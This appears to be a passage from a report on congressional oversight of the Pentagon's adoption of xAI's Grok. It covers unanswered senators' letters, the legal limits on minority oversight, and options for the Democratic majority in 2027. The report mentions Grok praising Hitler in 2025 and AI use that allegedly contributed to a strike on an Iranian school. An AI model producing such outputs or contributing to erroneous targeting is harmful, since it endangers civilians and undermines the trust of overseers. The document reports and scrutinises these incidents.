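In July 2026, Ossoff led another letter to Hegseth, this one about officers whose promotions Hegseth had reportedly blocked (Parks, *Democrats ask Hegseth for details about officer removals*, 7 July 2026). His office's announcement, *Sen. Ossoff, Colleagues Launch Inquiry into Reports That Hegseth Denied Military Officers' Promotions*, lists the February letter among his earlier efforts to hold the department to account but mentions no reply. This is weak evidence that none came, because the announcement gives no outcome for the other earlier letters it lists either.

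Hegseth may also have sent a reply with little substance. Agencies often answer such letters with a page or two restating public policy, which neither side has much reason to publish. If he had sent full answers about testing and data, the senators would probably have used them publicly, to claim a success or to criticize what he said.

Republicans were also unhappy with what the Pentagon told them. In September, WGAU's *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing on US defense strategy* (2026) reported growing tension over the flow of information to lawmakers. Two months earlier, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) had described a year of public disagreements between Congress and the department. So the lack of a public answer about Grok doesn't show that the Pentagon found the subject especially awkward to discuss.

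### Why the letter was only a request

The power to investigate the government belongs to the House and the Senate as bodies, and they exercise it mainly through committees. A committee can call officials to a hearing or issue a subpoena, a binding order to testify or hand over documents. Subpoenas normally need the chair's support or a committee vote, so the majority party controls them. Republicans held the majority in February 2026.

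The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal advice the rest of the executive branch follows, concluded in a May 2017 opinion that individual members of Congress cannot conduct oversight unless their chamber or a committee has authorized them to. This includes a committee's senior minority member. Individual members may ask for information, but the agency can decide whether and how to respond. The office added that agencies had generally given them only what was already public or what anyone could get under the Freedom of Information Act. On that view, Ossoff had roughly the same right to see the Pentagon's agreement with xAI as any member of the public.

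Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who then chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected strongly, arguing that every member of Congress votes on laws and budgets and needs information from agencies to do it well. The White House promised in response to try to answer members of both parties. In a second opinion in February 2019, the Office of Legal Counsel reaffirmed its legal conclusion but accepted that agencies may have good reasons to cooperate voluntarily.

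The executive branch wrote these opinions about its own duties, so they are hardly neutral. But the dispute is mostly about how much agencies should cooperate. Even Grassley's view would not have given the six senators a way to enforce their 2 March deadline.

### The law that lets five senators demand information

Section 2954 of title 5 of the US Code comes closer to what the senators needed. Under it, an agency "shall submit" information when any five members of the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee request it on a subject within the committee's jurisdiction. Any seven members of the House oversight committee have the same right. Five senators are less than a majority of the committee, so the minority party can use the law without the chair's permission.

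None of the six signatories sat on that committee, so they could not use the law themselves, but they could have asked its seven Democrats to do so. Two of the seven, Richard Blumenthal and Elissa Slotkin, joined Ossoff's letter about promotions in July. The Pentagon might have objected that military matters belong to the Armed Services Committee. The senators could reasonably have replied that the Homeland Security committee also oversees how well the government as a whole is run, and that the Pentagon was planning to give a chatbot to three million people.

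Even a valid request might not have produced any documents. The law sets no penalty for refusing and does not say whether members can sue. In 2017, House Democrats used the law to ask the GSA for records about the lease of a government building for Trump's Washington hotel, and the agency refused. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the members could sue. The Supreme Court agreed to review that ruling in 2023, but the Democrats dropped their case and the Court vacated the appeals court's ruling. It is still uncertain, then, whether a court would enforce such a request.

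Senate Democrats invoked the law anyway in July 2025 to demand the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein. A similar request about Grok would have taken little effort and, unlike an ordinary letter, would have obliged the Pentagon to explain why the law did not apply.

### Bills, budgets and nominations

Congress can also require answers by law. Lawmakers often use the yearly defense authorization act, which sets Pentagon policy, to demand reports or forbid particular purchases. In the act for 2026, they told the department to keep AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek off its systems and to set up a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models. That assessment could eventually cover some of the senators' questions about testing, but it would apply to every supplier and take much longer.

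By autumn, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, and *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. A ban on Grok by name would have had little chance in 2026, with Republicans in control of both chambers and Trump able to veto it. A requirement to test every supplier's model and report the results would have been easier to pass, because Republicans could have supported it without criticizing Musk. Congress does not appear to have enacted any restriction aimed at Grok that year.

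Spending bills give the six signatories their most direct way to press for an answer, because Durbin sits on the subcommittee that writes the Pentagon's. Such a bill can bar the department from spending money on something, and the committee can use the accompanying report to direct officials to answer questions by a set date. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a working draft on 15 November, six weeks into the fiscal year it was meant to fund. The signatories still had time to seek such wording, but they needed Republican votes in committee.

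Any senator can also place a hold on a nominee, which means refusing to let the Senate skip its slow formal procedure. Suitable nominees were available in November, when the Senate Armed Services Committee held hearings for three people nominated to run parts of the Navy, including Hung Cao, Trump's choice for secretary. But holds have a poor record against a determined Pentagon. Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, blocked hundreds of military promotions for most of 2023 over the department's abortion policy, and the policy did not change. Republicans weakened the tactic further in 2025 by allowing the Senate to confirm many civilian nominees in one vote. None of the six senators seems to have announced a hold over Grok, which would have been a drastic response to one unanswered letter.

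### What did other members of Congress ask?

Other Democrats wrote to the executive branch about Grok both before and after the February letter, and some of their questions were sharper.

Ten House Democrats wrote to Hegseth on 18 July 2025, four days after the Pentagon announced xAI's contract. They asked whether the department had independently verified that Musk could not unilaterally change Grok for Government or see sensitive material in it. They also asked whether changes to its behavior needed the department's approval, and whether anyone had audited Grok since it praised Hitler ten days earlier.

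The six senators did not ask about control after the launch, which was a serious omission because xAI had said that changes inside the company triggered the failures of 2025. The House members do not seem to have received a public reply either.

Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter of 10 September 2025 was mostly about how xAI got the contract. Her office says she asked whether officials had discussed it with Musk while he worked for the White House, and whether it had gone through a "DOGE review", a check by the cost-cutting group Musk had led. These questions are about possible favoritism, which the February letter does not mention. They were hard to answer from public records because, as DefenseScoop noted, the Pentagon had posted no contracting records for any of its four AI deals.

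Warren wrote again on 15 March 2026, after the news that Grok would enter classified systems. This time she asked for the agreement itself and every message about it between the department and Musk or xAI, as well as explanations. She also asked what would keep Grok from contributing to "erroneous targeting decisions", and whether it had gone through the Pentagon's usual test and evaluation. Her office's *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026) gives her deadline as 30 March.

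The six senators asked Hegseth to explain the safeguards. This gave him less of an excuse to refuse than a demand for documents would have, since officials can say that documents are classified or contain trade secrets. But a request for an explanation is also easier to satisfy with vague assurances.

The website HumanXAI (2026) presents Sean Parnell's remark about looking forward to Grok on GenAI.mil as the Pentagon's response to Warren's March letter. But Parnell, the Pentagon spokesman, had told The Wall Street Journal almost the same thing more than two weeks earlier. He may have repeated himself, or the site may have reused the earlier quotation. Either way, the remark answers none of Warren's ten questions.

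In her letter of 6 July, Warren asked about the contracts with the eight classified-network suppliers, how the department checks targeting information that AI produces, and what internal tests it uses to compare different companies' models for a particular job. The six senators had asked about a similar comparison, but Warren's question is more precise because it concerns performance on a particular job, and a model that is good at summaries may be bad at finding military targets. She also asked whether the department had offered any of the eight companies terms it had refused to Anthropic.

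In that letter she complained of the department's "continued refusal" to give Congress or the public answers. She was in a position to know, so the complaint suggests that the contract terms were still secret from her in July. It is weaker evidence that Hegseth never replied to her about Grok, because the earlier request she cites is a 23 March letter about Anthropic. But she raised her doubts about xAI's selection again in March, and she would have had less reason to do so if he had settled them the previous autumn.

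The last letter concerned Trump's own use of Grok. Jamie Raskin of Maryland and Robert Garcia of California, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, addressed it to him on 28 October 2026. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) cite press reports that Trump "spent hours" talking to Grok when Musk visited the Oval Office in December 2025. He reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro, and was told that many would probably celebrate. Trump ordered Maduro's capture a few weeks later.

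The two Democrats asked whether the reports were true. They also told Trump that his prompts and Grok's answers were government property under the Presidential Records Act, so he had to preserve them. This gave them a stronger basis than the February letter had, because Trump must keep official records whether or not he answers. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that they wanted a closed-door briefing by 11 November on records, contracts with AI companies, and security. It is unclear whether they got it.

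The reports don't establish that Grok influenced the decision to attack. A president can ask a chatbot about a plan he has already settled on, and Grok's prediction was not unusual. Raskin and Garcia also describe a strike on an Iranian school that killed at least 123 children, and a near-clash with a Chinese ship after a false intelligence report. They attribute both partly to the use of AI but don't say that the AI was Grok. Still, these incidents make Warren's questions about targeting more urgent than anything the six senators had asked. The Pentagon's AI chief had said under oath in June that Grok "enabled" strikes in the same war.

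Outside groups had no more success than lawmakers. According to Wilkinson, more than 30 of them wrote to the White House budget office for the third time in February 2026 to urge the government to stop using Grok. Several agencies continued to use it.

### Who did get answers?

xAI gave the fullest written answer to any of the congressional letters about Grok in its August 2025 reply to House members about the antisemitic posts. The company was no more obliged to answer than Hegseth was, but it had better reasons to, because it was trying to sell Grok to businesses and agencies after a public disgrace and could help its case by saying that a bug had caused the posts and had been fixed.

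The Pentagon had less to gain from answering because it had already chosen Grok, and any written promise about testing or logs could later embarrass it. At the senators' March deadline, Grok was not yet on GenAI.mil, so the honest answer to some questions would have been that the Pentagon had not decided yet.

The House letter to Musk was bipartisan, which may have helped it get an answer. But the letter about testing led by Jacky Rosen and James Lankford was also bipartisan, and Rosen said xAI never answered it. The House letter was about a bug the company had already fixed, which was a more comfortable subject than testing.

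Members can also get answers by questioning officials in person, if they sit on the right committee. Senator Jacky Rosen questioned Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, at a Commerce Committee hearing. *During Rosen Questioning, Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit to Not Using AI Bot*, from her office, treats his reply as evasive, but he had to respond on the spot and on video. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona pressed the Pentagon's Emil Michael about Anthropic in the same way, according to *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Points Out Contradiction in Pentagon’s Decision*, from Kelly's office.

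Hegseth appeared before the Armed Services Committee on 30 April, eight weeks after the February letter's deadline. The transcript (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026) lists Warren, Rosen and Kelly among the members present. None of the six signatories was on the committee, so they could not question him there. They would have been better placed if they had recruited a member to sign.

Lawsuits have revealed more about the Pentagon's use of AI than the letters have. Anthropic's case showed how the department tests each new version of Claude before using it. The claim that Grok helped in the strikes on Iran became public because the government wanted to protect a data center from a pollution suit. Officials can leave a senator's letter unanswered with few consequences, but a party that doesn't respond in court is likely to lose.

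### What changes in January 2027?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. They gained four Senate seats, giving them a majority of at least 51 to 49, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, Democrats will chair the committees and decide which hearings to hold and which subpoenas to issue.

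This largely removes the legal obstacle. Even in its 2017 opinion, the Justice Department accepted that committees and their chairs can conduct oversight, and that agencies should try to meet their requests. If the Democrat who takes over the Senate Armed Services Committee from Roger Wicker sent Hegseth the same four questions, the administration could not dismiss them as a private request.

The February signatories will gain less than their party does. Ossoff won a second term (Williams, 2026, *U.S. Sen. Jon Ossoff wins reelection in Georgia*), but he is the senior Democrat on the spending subcommittee for military bases and veterans, which doesn't handle Pentagon software. Durbin, whose subcommittee funds the Pentagon, did not run again and leaves the Senate in January.

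Hickenlooper may be the best placed of the six to get an answer. He is in line to chair the subcommittee on consumer protection, technology and data privacy, which could question Musk's company directly. The company has its own copy of the Pentagon agreement and can't claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal communications secret. It could still argue that parts of the agreement are classified.

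*Congressman calls for tougher Pentagon oversight in bid for committee chair* (Sampson, 2026) reports that Adam Smith of Washington wants to chair the House Armed Services Committee again. The day after the election, he called for more public testimony from Pentagon leaders and a new subcommittee for investigations. He also promised to examine contracts for "sweetheart deals and favoritism", according to *Smith Statement on HASC Democrats' Priorities for the 120th Congress* (House Armed Services Committee Democrats, 2026). Warren's suspicions about xAI's contract fit that description well. But Smith named neither Grok nor AI, and his list also includes the war with Iran, strikes in Latin America, troops in American cities and the removal of officers, so any inquiry into Grok may have to wait.

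Hegseth could also resist a subpoena. If he claimed executive privilege, the dispute could take years. A chamber can vote to hold an official in contempt, but it then depends on Trump's Justice Department to prosecute. The law that lets the Senate ask a court to enforce its subpoenas generally does not cover officials who withhold information on the government's behalf.

The new majority will probably get further by bargaining. The Pentagon needs a spending bill every year, and its nominees need the Senate's approval. A Democratic majority can delay a nominee indefinitely, which no single senator could do in 2026. It could withhold a vote until the Pentagon released Grok's test results or let senators read the contract behind closed doors. That would not require Trump's signature, whereas a law restricting Grok would need either his signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override his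 veto.
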